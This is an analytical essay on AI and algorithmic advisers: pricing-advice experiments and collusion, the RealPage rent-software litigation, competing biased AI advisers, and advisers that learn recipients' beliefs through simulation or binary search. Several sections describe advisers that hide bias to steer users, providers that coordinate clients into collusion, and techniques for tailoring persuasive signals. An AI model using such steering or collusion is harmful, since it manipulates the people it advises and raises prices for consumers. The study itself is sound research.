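With three-round punishments, the average price was about the same as without advice (p = 0.818), but prices varied far more between groups, with some close to the collusive price and others near the competitive one. With gentle punishments, prices were significantly lower than without advice. After sellers cut their prices in the first round, the recommended price fell from 10 to an average of 5.33, and sellers kept undercutting it. Many markets got stuck at a price of 1, while the algorithm kept recommending 10 because all the sellers were charging the same price.

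In an exploratory analysis, Hunold and Werner found that recommendations lowered prices in markets whose sellers were less inclined to punish unfair treatment, and that the effect became more favourable to collusion as that inclination rose. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each condition had only six independent groups. If the pattern is real, a provider who knew its clients well could do better than these two algorithms.

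The results of these two experiments are the reverse of what theory predicts. Sellers who might always meet again could rationally follow their algorithm, but on average it failed. Advice did reduce output among firms that knew which period was the last, although in theory they should have ignored it. Research summarised by Rebholz and colleagues also finds that collusion is usually easier when firms compete on price than when they choose quantities. Ignorance of the adviser's aim could explain the reversal, but so could the temptation to cheat. A lone price-cutter could earn 170% more than by colluding, compared with 33% more for a lone firm deviating in the Cournot market, even from the joint-profit maximum. The experiments also differed in whether firms shared their advice.

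Real firms can refuse to use an algorithm at all. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) point out in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* that refusing can be a profitable way to cheat, as it is in the Cournot market, where a firm does best if only its rivals follow the advice. They warn that studies that assume firms adopt the algorithm may overestimate the risk of collusion.

### What an intermediary can add to advice

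Human intermediaries have long helped cartels, and they usually do more than recommend. *Mediated Collusion* (Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024) studies an intermediary who tells bidders in a procurement auction what to bid and can penalise those who disobey, for instance by having everyone compete normally in later auctions. The cartel's maximum profit rises with the largest penalty available and with how much the auction discloses about the bids, presumably because disclosure makes disobedience easier to detect.

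A penalty for disobeying relaxes the obedience constraints, since a firm obeys unless it would gain more than the penalty by disobeying. In the Cournot market, a penalty of 272 would make informed firms willing to produce 16.50. A penalty of 68 would make them willing to produce 20.6, the output at which the biased advice settles. Hiding the bias can therefore have the same effect on output as a penalty of 68, even if the adviser has no power to punish.

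Private information about the market gives an intermediary another source of influence. Suppose Hunold and Werner's sellers faced either 20 or 40 customers, with equal chances, and that a price war would cost each seller 200. If they knew there were 40 customers, a seller could gain 227 by cutting its price from 10 to 9, so collusion at 10 would break down. With 20 customers, the gain would be only 113. Sellers who don't know the number expect to gain 170, which is less than a price war would cost them. An intermediary that alone knows demand can therefore keep them colluding by withholding the number.

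*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses this kind of intermediary in a repeated pricing game where the intermediary observes either demand or costs. Its best policy is upper censorship, which reveals the exact state if it is below a threshold and otherwise reveals only that it is above. Prices then react less to changes in the market, and in some states they exceed the monopoly price.

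A real pricing service can also benefit its clients legitimately, by matching prices to demand better than they could. *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington, 2026) models a data company (the hub) that coordinates the prices of competing clients (the spokes). The more the algorithm improves pricing, the more the firms gain from colluding through it and the higher the collusive markup. Evidence that a pricing service is useful therefore does not show that it is harmless. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington adds that a provider may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level even without its clients' support or knowledge. The participants who received biased advice were in much the same position as clients of such a provider.

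### RealPage and the rental market

RealPage, a Texas software company, sells programs that landlords use to set rents. *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the programs produce figures for particular floor plans and individual flats. In 2022, the news organisation ProPublica investigated how the company helped landlords decide on rents, and quoted legal experts who thought this could lead to cartel-like behaviour.

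In 2024 the US government and several states sued RealPage, and later added large landlords to the case. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software used confidential data from competing landlords to set rents, and had features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' prices. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to price about a third of all one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, as the local station WSOC-TV reported in *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

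RealPage continued to deny wrongdoing after it settled with the federal government in November 2025, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *RealPage settles with feds over alleged ‘algorithmic collusion’*. In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement, which contains no admission of wrongdoing. WSOC-TV confirmed that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

Renters have brought a separate class action in Tennessee. In October 2026, the court gave final approval to settlements in which 41 landlords and property managers will pay $359.9 million. They too deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations of collusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. RealPage is not part of these settlements, and the renters' claims against it continue.

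The federal settlement restricts which data RealPage's software may use and how it may recommend rents. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old, and those models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases or aligned prices. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the settlement lasts seven years but may end after four.

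The limits on data would make it harder for the software to act as Sugaya and Wolitzky's intermediary, which relies on having more information about the market than its clients have. The limits would do less against the kind of advice that Rebholz and colleagues studied, because their algorithm used only outputs that every participant could see and reduced production through a constant bias. The rules on features come closer to addressing such advice, but a monitor would have to compare the recommended rents with those that would be best for each landlord alone.

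The settlements also do not establish how much the software raised rents, if it did. The plan for dividing the $359.9 million uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. These estimates help determine each renter's share, but the court has not found that renters overpaid by those amounts.

Comparing rents before and after landlords adopted the software would not show whether they had coordinated, because software that tracks demand better would raise rents in a busy market even if every landlord used it independently. Harrington (2024) proposes a test based on how many firms adopt a pricing algorithm. The average price that adopters charge should rise with the number of adopters if firms coordinate their decisions to adopt, but should not depend on that number if they decide independently. Applying the test to rents would still require accounting for the possibility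 that more landlords adopt the software in cities where rents are already rising.

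## Several AI advisers at once

The clients of a pricing service all take recommendations from the same algorithm, but most people who want advice from an AI system can choose among several. Competition might limit how far any one adviser can steer its users, depending on which users each adviser reaches. When advisers with different biases advise the same user, competition can force them to tell her everything relevant to her decision. But when a few providers each advise many clients who deal with one another, a large provider can lead its clients to behave in ways they would never choose separately.

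### Advisers whose biases cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who consults several medical AI models. Each model prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours the drugs of the company that built or sponsors it. Each drug has only one maker, so when one company sells more, another sells less. If every relevant company has a model, the biases cancel out when the models' utilities are averaged, leaving the doctor's own utility.

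The general condition is that the user's utility lies close to a weighted combination of the advisers' utilities. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a in state y, and U_i(a, y) the utility of adviser i. There must be non-negative weights w_i that add up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

|Σ w_i × U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

ε is the alignment error. No single adviser has to be closely aligned with the user, and she doesn't need to find the weights, which are used only in the proof.

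Suppose drug A is better than drug B for 40% of patients. The models can identify these patients, but the doctor can't. Her payoff is 1 if she prescribes the better drug and 0 otherwise. Each model shares this payoff, but also gains 0.8 when she prescribes its sponsor's drug and loses 0.8 when she prescribes the rival's. Each model's payoff is therefore higher when she prescribes its sponsor's drug, even to patients for whom the other drug is better.

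If the doctor had only model A, its best rule would recommend drug A whenever that drug is better and for two thirds of the other patients. She would be right 60% of the time, the same as if she always prescribed drug B. We can then add a second model that at first provides no information.

| | Doctor is right | Patients given drug A | Model A's payoff | Model B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A uses its best rule, model B says nothing | 60% | 80% | 1.08 | 0.12 |
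| Either model discloses the better drug | 100% | 40% | 0.84 | 1.16 |

Model B gains by disclosing, so the first row is not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every other outcome in which the doctor makes mistakes. The two models' payoffs always add up to twice hers, so if she is sometimes wrong, disclosure would raise the total and at least one model would gain from it. When the biases cancel only approximately, she can lose up to 2ε, because the weighted sum may differ from her payoff by up to ε both before and after disclosure.

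The example depends on its exact assumptions, though. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and each model gains 0.8 from its sponsor's drug but loses nothing when she chooses otherwise. The average of the models' utilities then exceeds hers by 0.4 whenever she prescribes either drug. Setting c to −0.2 leaves an alignment error of 0.2, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.4. Although competition corrects the biases on which the advisers disagree, it need not correct one they share, such as the bias here towards prescribing a drug.

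### Same bias, opposite bias

Suppose two advisers both want the single firm from the first example to invest. If one uses the best rule for a lone adviser and the other says nothing, the firm invests 75% of the time and earns 0. Neither adviser can do better, so this is an equilibrium, and it would remain one with ten such advisers.

There is also an equilibrium in which both advisers disclose the state, because neither can hide what the other reveals. As Collina and colleagues explain, *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) uses this observation to show that a fully revealing equilibrium exists whenever at least two advisers can disclose everything. The bad equilibrium is still possible, however. The weighted-combination condition gives a stronger result because it protects the user in every equilibrium.

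Suppose one adviser wants the firm to invest and the other wants it to stay out. Either can make the firm invest exactly half the time by disclosing the state, so in equilibrium neither can do better than that. If the first adviser left the state in doubt, the second could reveal most of the good states and send the same message in the rest as in the bad states. The firm would then stay out in some good states and invest less than half the time. Similarly, if the second adviser left the state in doubt, the first could make the firm invest more than half the time, so both must disclose everything.

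These two advisers do not meet the weighted-combination condition, because neither one's utility depends on the state, so no weighted combination of their utilities can either. The condition is sufficient to protect a user but not necessary. According to Collina and colleagues, Ravindran and Cui (2020) had already shown that advisers with directly opposed interests reveal the state in every equilibrium. That earlier result needs a technical assumption that can hold only if the recipient has a different best action in each state, as the firm does. The weighted-combination condition also covers decisions with many more states than actions, and advisers who agree on some things.

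### What the guarantees assume

Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees, which differ in how the user takes advice.

| How the user takes advice | Further assumption | Her payoff in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the advisers and responds optimally | A perfectly aligned adviser could teach her which action is best | At most 2ε below what that adviser would give her |
| Consults all the advisers, reports her estimates honestly and chooses with some randomness | Her information and theirs are substitutes | At most 2ε below full information, less further losses from estimation errors and randomness |
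| Evaluates all the advisers, then uses only the best one | None | At most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her |

The assumption in the first row means it doesn't matter which adviser discloses. The doctor who learns which drug is better prescribes it, whoever told her. If she learned slightly different things from different advisers, each adviser would be considering a different outcome, and the sum of their payoffs would no longer determine the result.

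The second guarantee allows for such differences. A perfectly aligned adviser now only has to teach the user the approximate value of each action. But a user who always takes the action with the highest estimate might switch actions over a tiny difference in what she heard. She therefore chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated payoff), so small differences have small effects. Choosing randomly lowers her expected payoff by at most log(number of actions)/λ. Her information and the advisers' are substitutes if knowing theirs makes her own less useful, as when both have noisy readings of the same thing.

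This version is far from practical. Suppose the user has two actions and wants estimates within 0.1 of the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% reliability. The proof then uses a conversation of about 60 trillion rounds. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

The third guarantee seems the most useful. It would suit a hospital that tests several systems before signing a contract with one. Any adviser can get the user to choose it by offering the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use, and she then behaves the same way whichever adviser offers it. The advisers care about what she does, not about being chosen for its own sake, so an adviser may offer better information just to keep her from following a rival. But the guarantee requires her to measure accurately how well she would do with each system.

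All three guarantees also require the advisers to take one another into account. Collina and colleagues show why with an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence attorney. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. The defence attorney gets 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant, 1 for acquitting a guilty one and 0 for a conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's.

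Suppose the prosecutor and the defence attorney each design their evidence while ignoring the other. The prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence attorney reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones, which makes the report just convincing enough for the judge to acquit. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. She would do equally well by hearing no evidence and convicting everyone, so the two advisers have not helped her, even though they are perfectly balanced. If the prosecutor took the defence attorney's strategy into account, he would disclose the truth and raise his own payoff from 2/3 to 4/3.

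A user who asks two AI models for their opinions may be in the judge's position if each developer tuned its model on conversations in which users consulted no other model. The second opinion then protects her less than the theorems suggest. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that the equilibria they rely on are hard to compute even in simpler games, and that their results require the user to draw correct conclusions from everything she hears. They also assume that advisers are committed to their rules, which they expect to fit less well as AI systems carry more memory between conversations.

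### Do the biases of real models cancel?

The models' biases could cancel if developers all aim at the user's true utility and miss it in random directions. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models this would take. With two actions and two states, their formula gives 254 models for a 95% chance that the alignment error is at most 0.1. The models' errors must also be independent, which is doubtful when a few developers train on much of the same text.

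The researchers tested the condition on three datasets. One was ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 cases with a prompt that described an ordinary person, and treated these scores as the user's utility. They then made 100 advisers by rewording the prompt. Another was MovieLens, a set of film ratings, where the user's utility was the average human rating and the advisers were 100 variations of a prompt. In each case they looked for the weighted combination of advisers that best matched the user's utility, and checked it on examples they had not used to choose the weights.

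| | Reduction in mean squared error compared with the best single adviser | Advisers with a positive weight |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | about 52% | about 18 of 100 |
| MovieLens | about 75%, or 71% if the weights must add up to one | about 26 of 100 |

The MovieLens result is stronger evidence, because in the ETHICS test the same language model served as both the "human" and the advisers. Collina and colleagues found similar results with more varied advisers, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, and fans of different genres for the films.

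The simple average of all the advisers did poorly in both tests, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser. If the advisers had missed the target in random directions, averaging should have worked well. They probably shared some errors, which carefully chosen weights could reduce.

OpinionQA contains questions from American opinion polls. The advisers were nine language models, and the users were real respondents, 50 from each of four surveys on different topics. The best combination of models consistently matched the respondents' answers more closely than the best single model, and the match generally improved with more models.

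These tests measure average squared error, while the guarantees depend on the largest error over all actions and states, though the third guarantee needs the condition to hold only for outcomes that can arise in equilibrium or under the user's ideal rule. Even on average, a 52% fall in squared error is only a 31% fall in the typical error. The tests therefore show that a market of models can be better aligned than any of its members, but not that it is aligned well enough to protect a user.

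Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for small games in which the user picks one of up to six advisers. Her payoff never fell below the guaranteed level and usually exceeded it. Adding a second adviser raised it substantially in most cases. The calculations didn't use language models to choose strategies, so they test the theory rather than how AI developers behave.

### An adviser who expects a second opinion

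A user may also consult several advisers without understanding how they respond to one another. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model an adviser whose client may also ask a personal AI assistant. The adviser could be a financial professional or a company's decision-support system. The adviser can predict what the assistant will say, perhaps by asking it the same question, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it.

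The client wants to estimate a number. She averages her own initial estimate, the adviser's recommendation and, if she consults it, the assistant's answer, with weights that reflect how much she trusts each. The adviser wants her final estimate to be as close as possible to a target r, which may be the truth or something that suits the adviser better. Let μ be her initial estimate, S the assistant's answer, p the probability that she consults it, and k the adviser's weight relative to her initial estimate. Let t be the assistant's weight relative to the other two combined. The adviser's best recommendation is

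r + (r − μ)/k + Δ × (r − S), where Δ = (1 + 1/k) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p].

The second term corrects her initial estimate, and the third pushes in the opposite direction from the assistant.

Suppose the target and the client's own estimate are both 100, and the assistant's answer is 80. The client trusts the adviser as much as herself and the assistant twice as much as either, so k and t are both 1.

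| Chance that she consults the assistant | Adviser recommends | Her estimate if she doesn't consult it | Her estimate if she does | Adviser's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 50% | 108 | 104 | 92 | 40 |
| 67% | 113 | 107 | 93 | 44 |
| 90% | 128 | 114 | 97 | 28 |
| 100% | 140 | – | 100 | 0 |

If the client always asks the assistant and its answer is predictable, the adviser can cancel the assistant's effect completely. A predictable second opinion limits the adviser only when the adviser can't tell whether the client will seek it. An unpredictable one limits the adviser further, because the adviser can't offset an answer without knowing it in advance.

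The exaggeration also harms clients who seek no second opinion. If 90% of clients consult the assistant, the other 10% receive a recommendation of 128 intended for people who have also heard 80, and they end up at 114.

This conclusion depends on the client being naive. She treats the adviser's number as an honest estimate and never considers that the adviser may be offsetting something. A client who understood such strategies, as the doctor in the earlier example does, would undo the exaggeration. The assistant in this model also has no aims of its own and doesn't respond to the adviser.

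Liu and Sinchaisri ran an online forecasting game in which 69 participants made a forecast, received numerical advice under the labels "enterprise AI" and "personal AI", and could then revise their forecast. When participants saw both recommendations, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. People seem to average their advisers roughly as the model assumes.

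In some rounds, the enterprise AI offset the personal AI's error with an equal error in the opposite direction, so the average of the two was correct. Participants did not know this. Their average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise AI made no adjustment. The 95% interval for this difference of 5.5 runs from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5, so the result does not establish a benefit. The adjustment would have worked perfectly only if participants had ignored their own forecasts and trusted both AIs equally.

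In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. The codes always came in the same order, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the gap. Twenty participants never saw the advice, and three always did. If real clients also have such fixed habits, an adviser who could recognise these would have little doubt about whether to exaggerate.

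### Providers whose clients meet one another

The user in Collina and colleagues' study decides alone. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when a few AI providers advise large populations whose members affect one another. An existing example is online advertising, where a single bidding platform may act for several advertisers competing for the same space. Shaki and co-author Kraus also worked on the study of joint deviations by recipients.

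In this model, clients meet at random to play a game, and each client follows one provider. Nobody knows which provider the other players follow. A provider chooses what to tell its clients in each role, such as buyer or seller, and wants the highest total payoff for its own clients. It has no private information about the state, so its influence comes entirely from instructing many people at once.

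This influence changes nothing if each provider serves only one role, such as advising only buyers or only sellers. A provider's clients then never meet each other, so its advice to one does not affect the others. It does best to tell each client to respond optimally to the other side, as she would have done anyway. Shaki and colleagues prove that the equilibria are then exactly those of the original game. A provider that serves both roles will sometimes advise both parties to the same encounter, and must then account for the harm one client does to the other.

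Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets −2. If both defect, each gets −4. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role, and another advises the remaining 10%.

The large provider tells all its clients to cooperate. They meet each other 90% of the time and the small provider's clients, who defect, the other 10%, so they average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. They would average −4 if the large provider told them all to defect, and −2.7 if it told those in one role to cooperate and those in the other to defect. The small provider tells its clients to defect because they rarely meet each other, and they average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. Shaki and colleagues prove that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the payoffs, the clients of a sufficiently large provider always do worse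 than those of its small rival.

The size of the providers also determines whether any cooperation survives. With these payoffs, a provider that advises less than a quarter of the players in each role does best by recommending defection, whatever its rivals do.

| Number of equally large providers | Instructions in equilibrium | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone cooperates | −2 |
| 2 or 3 | Clients in one role cooperate, those in the other defect (one possible equilibrium) | −2.5 |
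| 5 or more | Everyone defects | −4 |

With two or three providers, the clients who cooperate get −5 and those who defect get 0. A provider that cares about its clients' total payoff may therefore sacrifice some of them for the others.

In other games, a large provider's clients do better than a small one's. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority split a prize of 100. The providers again have shares of 90% and 10%, and each picks a number at random and gives it to all its clients. When the two numbers differ, the large provider's clients are nearly always in the majority. Over all encounters, the large provider's clients average 34.7 and the small provider's average 21.3. Shaki and colleagues prove that the larger of two providers has the advantage in every equilibrium of this game. They also construct a game with ten roles that rewards groups of exactly four.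 In that game, a provider with four of the roles does better per client than rivals with five and one.

### Cooperation between providers

With five equal providers, a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma ends in universal defection. If the providers expect to face each other repeatedly, they can do as well for their clients as a single provider would. Shaki and colleagues prove a version of game theory's folk theorem. It covers any combination of average payoffs that the providers could jointly produce and that gives each one more than the others could limit it to. If the providers are patient enough, some set of strategies comes as close as desired to those payoffs, and no provider can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the others can limit a provider to −4, so universal cooperation at −2 qualifies. A collusive price would also qualify if the clients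 were competing sellers.

To deter cheating, the providers need to know whom to punish. They can see what the players in their clients' encounters did, but not who advised them. Shaki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a planner, a burglar and a driver in a robbery, who must each accuse one of the others to the police. If the planner accuses the burglar, the burglar accuses the driver, and the driver accuses the planner, each is accused only once and the police can't convict anyone. If two of them accuse the third, the third pays a fine and the other two get a reward. Suppose three providers each advise 80% of the clients in a different role and 10% in each of the other two. One day, 1% of burglars accuse the planner instead of the driver. The provider that advises most burglars might be responsible, but either of the others also advises enough burglars to have caused it.

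The solution is to review the providers in turn. At secret, random moments, the provider under review tells all its clients in each role to take the same action, which visibly changes the totals. Suppose the provider that mainly advises planners is under review and has its burglars name the planner. It advises only 10% of burglars, so if 11% name the planner, another provider must be cheating. That clears the provider under review, and the next one takes its place. A cheating provider can't clear itself this way, because it can't move the totals further than its own share allows. If the totals change too often during its review and nothing clears it, the others punish it for a fixed period.

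The proof shows that a large number of providers is not enough to prevent them from acting together. But it assumes that they all already follow an elaborate scheme and know each other's exact shares, or at least how those shares vary. The theorem doesn't predict that they would find such a scheme. It also allows many outcomes, including some that are barely better for the providers than being punished.

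### Why would a client obey?

This model's weakest assumption is that clients do as they are told. A client of the large provider who defects when told to cooperate gets −0.4 on average instead of −2.3. Defection is better for her against any opponent, so no recommendation to cooperate can satisfy an obedience constraint. If a quarter of the provider's clients realized this and defected, they would average −1.3, while those who still obeyed would get about −3.

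Repeating the game doesn't solve this problem. Providers deter each other through punishment, but a single client is too small to affect the totals they observe, so she can defect every time without anyone noticing.

Shaki and colleagues reply that people often follow AI advice even when it conflicts with their own judgement and interests. They cite a study in which participants agreed with ChatGPT's incorrect answer in 9 of 13 cases. They add that some clients may be software agents with little ability to reason. They call full compliance a strong but well-grounded approximation.

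The evidence about people comes from situations that are not very similar to this one. Someone who accepts a wrong answer usually doesn't know it is wrong, whereas the gain from defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to see. The firms in the output experiment followed advice that cost them a little money, probably without noticing, but sellers who could profit from an obvious price cut often made it. The reply is more convincing for software agents. An advertiser that hands its bidding to a platform does not decide whether to obey in each auction, because the platform places the bids.

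Such a client can still change provider. With shares of 90% and 10%, a client gains 1.9 by moving from the large provider to the small one. If clients move until the large provider's share falls to 60%, its remaining clients average −3.2 and the small provider's clients average −1.6, so the large provider's clients still have reason to leave. Shaki and colleagues keep the shares fixed and leave switching to later work.

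They also assume that a provider cares about its clients as a group. They acknowledge that current systems are typically meant to give each user the most useful answer. A provider that judged every answer separately would tell each client to defect, however many clients it had. They argue that this focus on individual users could change as developers train models on feedback from large numbers of users, and point out that pricing algorithms have learned to collude without being instructed to.

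### From one navigation app to many

Drivers can benefit from shared guidance without obeying it blindly, because the adviser has information they lack. In the two-road example, a single app lowered the average travel time from 1 to 0.875 by sending only half the drivers to road A on clear days. Suppose instead that several apps of equal size can observe the state of the road, each driver uses one app, and each app minimises the average travel time of its own users.

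If x is the share of all drivers on road A on a clear day, each of them saves 1 − x. An app that sends a share a of all drivers to road A saves its users a × (1 − x) in total. This total includes the delay that its users on road A cause each other, but not the delay they cause other apps' users. In equilibrium, each of n apps sends a share of 1/(n + 1) to road A.

| Number of apps | Drivers on road A on clear days | Average cost over all days |
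|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.875 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.889 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.931 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.959 |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 1 |

The obedience constraints hold in every row. A driver who hears "A" knows the road is clear and not yet full, and one who hears "B" thinks an accident is more likely than not.

Adding apps reduces their influence here, which leaves drivers worse off because a single app would have used its influence to help them. The apps could get back to 0.875 if they dealt with each other repeatedly and punished any app that sent too many of its users to road A. The whole benefit would disappear if drivers also consulted a service that simply reported accidents. That kind of competition protects Collina and colleagues' doctor, who can learn the truth without affecting other doctors, but drivers who learn the truth can slow each other down.

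Additional advisers therefore weaken an adviser's influence over a recipient who listens to all of them, provided that their biases differ and each takes the others into account. If each recipient listens to only one adviser, an adviser's influence depends on how often its own recipients affect each other. Dividing recipients among more advisers weakens that influence, unless the advisers can enforce an agreement among themselves. Without such an agreement, breaking up a dominant provider would lengthen drivers' journeys and, for the same reason, lower prices in a market where every seller had followed that provider's advice.

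## An adviser that learns how its recipients respond

In most of the earlier examples, the adviser knew what its recipients believed and wanted, and could work out the best signalling rule from that. A real adviser has to learn these things, and a more capable AI system should be better at learning them. Such a system could also compute signalling rules for larger groups and argue more persuasively.

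### Testing messages on a simulated recipient

Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, study an adviser that can test messages on a simulation of the recipient before sending one. The recipient chooses between two actions, "act" and "don't act", and earns 1 if it acts in the good state or doesn't act in the bad one. The adviser always wants it to act. The adviser knows which beliefs the recipient might hold, but not which one it holds, because the recipient has private evidence.

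In each query, the adviser gives the simulation a signalling rule and one message, and learns what the recipient would do after receiving it. If the rule sends the message with probability s₁ in the good state and s₀ in the bad state, the recipient acts when its prior belief in the good state is at least s₀/(s₀ + s₁). Each query therefore tells the adviser whether that belief is at or above a threshold of the adviser's choosing.

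Suppose the recipient's belief that the state is good is either 25% (a pessimist) or 75% (an optimist), with equal chances. Without a query, the adviser does best with two messages. It sends a strong message in three quarters of good states and one quarter of bad ones, and a weak message otherwise. The optimist acts after either message, and the pessimist acts only after the strong one, which is 37.5% of the time, so the average rate of action is 68.75%. A single query at a threshold of 50% reveals which one the adviser faces. The adviser then says nothing to the optimist, who acts anyway, and recommends action to the pessimist in every good state and a third of bad ones. The pessimist now acts half the time, which raises the average to 75%.

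The table adds a second example, using four beliefs from the paper with probabilities of 35%, 30%, 30% and 5%, ordered from the highest belief to the lowest.

| Beliefs the recipient might hold | No query | One query | Two queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or 25% | 68.75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% or 10% | 74.6% | 77% | 78% |

With queries, the adviser can do at most as well as it would if it knew the recipient's belief exactly. For the single firm whose own reading of the market was right 80% of the time, one query would raise investment from 58% to 65%. Asking that firm about its reading would not have helped, so a simulation can supply information the firm would not volunteer.

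To choose its queries, the adviser lists the T possible beliefs in order. It computes the best signalling rule for each run of neighbouring beliefs, assuming the recipient's belief is somewhere in that run. With K queries, each depending on the answers so far, it can tell apart up to 2^K runs. It finds the best places to cut the list by dynamic programming, which builds the solution for a long list from the solutions for shorter ones. It asks about the middle cut first, and each answer rules out half of the remaining runs. The computing time grows only with the cube of T. Choosing the query with the largest immediate gain can lead to a worse final result. With four beliefs and two queries, for example, the first query has to split the list in the middle, because otherwise the second can't finish separating the beliefs.

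The adviser can use an imperfect simulation if it allows for the simulation's errors. Suppose the single firm's adviser thinks the firm initially gives the good state a 50% chance, when the firm actually gives it 49%. The usual best rule recommends investment in half of bad states. Under that rule, hearing "invest" would raise the firm's belief to only 65.8%, just short of the two thirds it needs, so it would never invest. If the adviser recommends investment in 48% of bad states instead, the firm invests 74% of the time. Harris and colleagues build in such a margin by designing the rule for a recipient slightly more sceptical than the simulated one. The adviser's loss then grows gradually with the simulation's error.

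One proposal is to simulate recipients with language models, illustrated by three replies from GPT-4. In the example, a seller offers a designer bag and promises to recommend every real bag and a quarter of the fakes. GPT-4 assumed that 10% of bags in a seedy alley are real, 50% in a street market and 90% in a designer shop. After a recommendation, it correctly raised these to 31%, 80% and 97%, and bought the bag everywhere except in the alley. These replies show that the model can apply Bayes' rule when someone spells out the signalling rule. To simulate a particular buyer usefully, it would also have to reproduce that buyer's starting belief and mistakes.

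### Learning from the recipient's own choices

An adviser without a simulation can learn from how the recipient responds to real advice. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a company that sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text the model processes. The company has its own estimate of whether a request will succeed, and always prefers the customer to proceed. It doesn't know how optimistic the customer is, but each decision to proceed or stop reveals whether the customer's belief is above or below some threshold. The company can therefore narrow down the belief by binary search, as with the simulation.

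A customer who realises this can occasionally stop when proceeding would be better, in order to appear more sceptical and get better information later. Li and Lin discourage this with a delay. The adviser records a response but waits a fixed number of periods before using it, so the customer loses by pretending today and benefits only much later. The customer may still mislead the adviser when there is almost nothing to lose by doing so, but this causes only a small error in the estimate. Over T periods, the adviser's total loss from not having known the belief at the start grows no faster than the square of log T.

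The method requires the recipient to be less patient than the adviser. That seems plausible for an individual customer of a large AI company, but less so for a firm that expects to use the same adviser for years. The adviser also learns about only one recipient. With two firms, each firm's response depends on what it thinks the other has heard, and the adviser would have to learn that too.

### What an adviser can compute

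With two firms, the adviser's problem was a linear program with eight probabilities. With twenty firms, and still two actions and two states, it has about two million probabilities, and with a hundred firms about 2.5 × 10³⁰. If the hundred firms are identical, the adviser only has to decide how many of them should hear "invest" in each state, which takes 202 probabilities. The difficulty therefore comes from differences between the recipients as well as from their number.

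In *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents*, Sun and Nayyar (2026) consider an adviser that recommends actions to two agents in each period, where the agents' actions change the situation they face. If recommendations can depend on everything that has happened, the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with time. Sun and Nayyar show that the adviser does just as well if it considers only the current situation, and that it can find the best recommendations by solving a series of linear programs backwards from the last period. In their model, the adviser knows both agents' payoffs.

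Other problems have no such shortcut. Dughmi and Xu (2016) developed algorithms for persuasion and studied how hard the best rules are to compute. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* shows that finding the best rule can be NP-hard even with a single recipient whose goals the adviser shares, if the adviser may reveal only a few features of each case and the recipient draws correct conclusions from the choice of features. With several voters, as mentioned earlier, it can be NP-hard even to approximate the best public signal well, although private rules can be easier to compute. Harris and colleagues find that choosing queries becomes NP-complete if the adviser can ask about arbitrary groups of beliefs instead of thresholds.

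No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists. A very capable system would face the same obstacle, but the obstacle might not matter much in practice. These results concern the hardest instances, and real markets and electorates may have a structure that makes them easier. The adviser also doesn't need the best rule, only one that moves the group far enough. An auditor who wants to prove that no rule could do serious damage has a harder task than the adviser, because the proof has to cover every possible rule.

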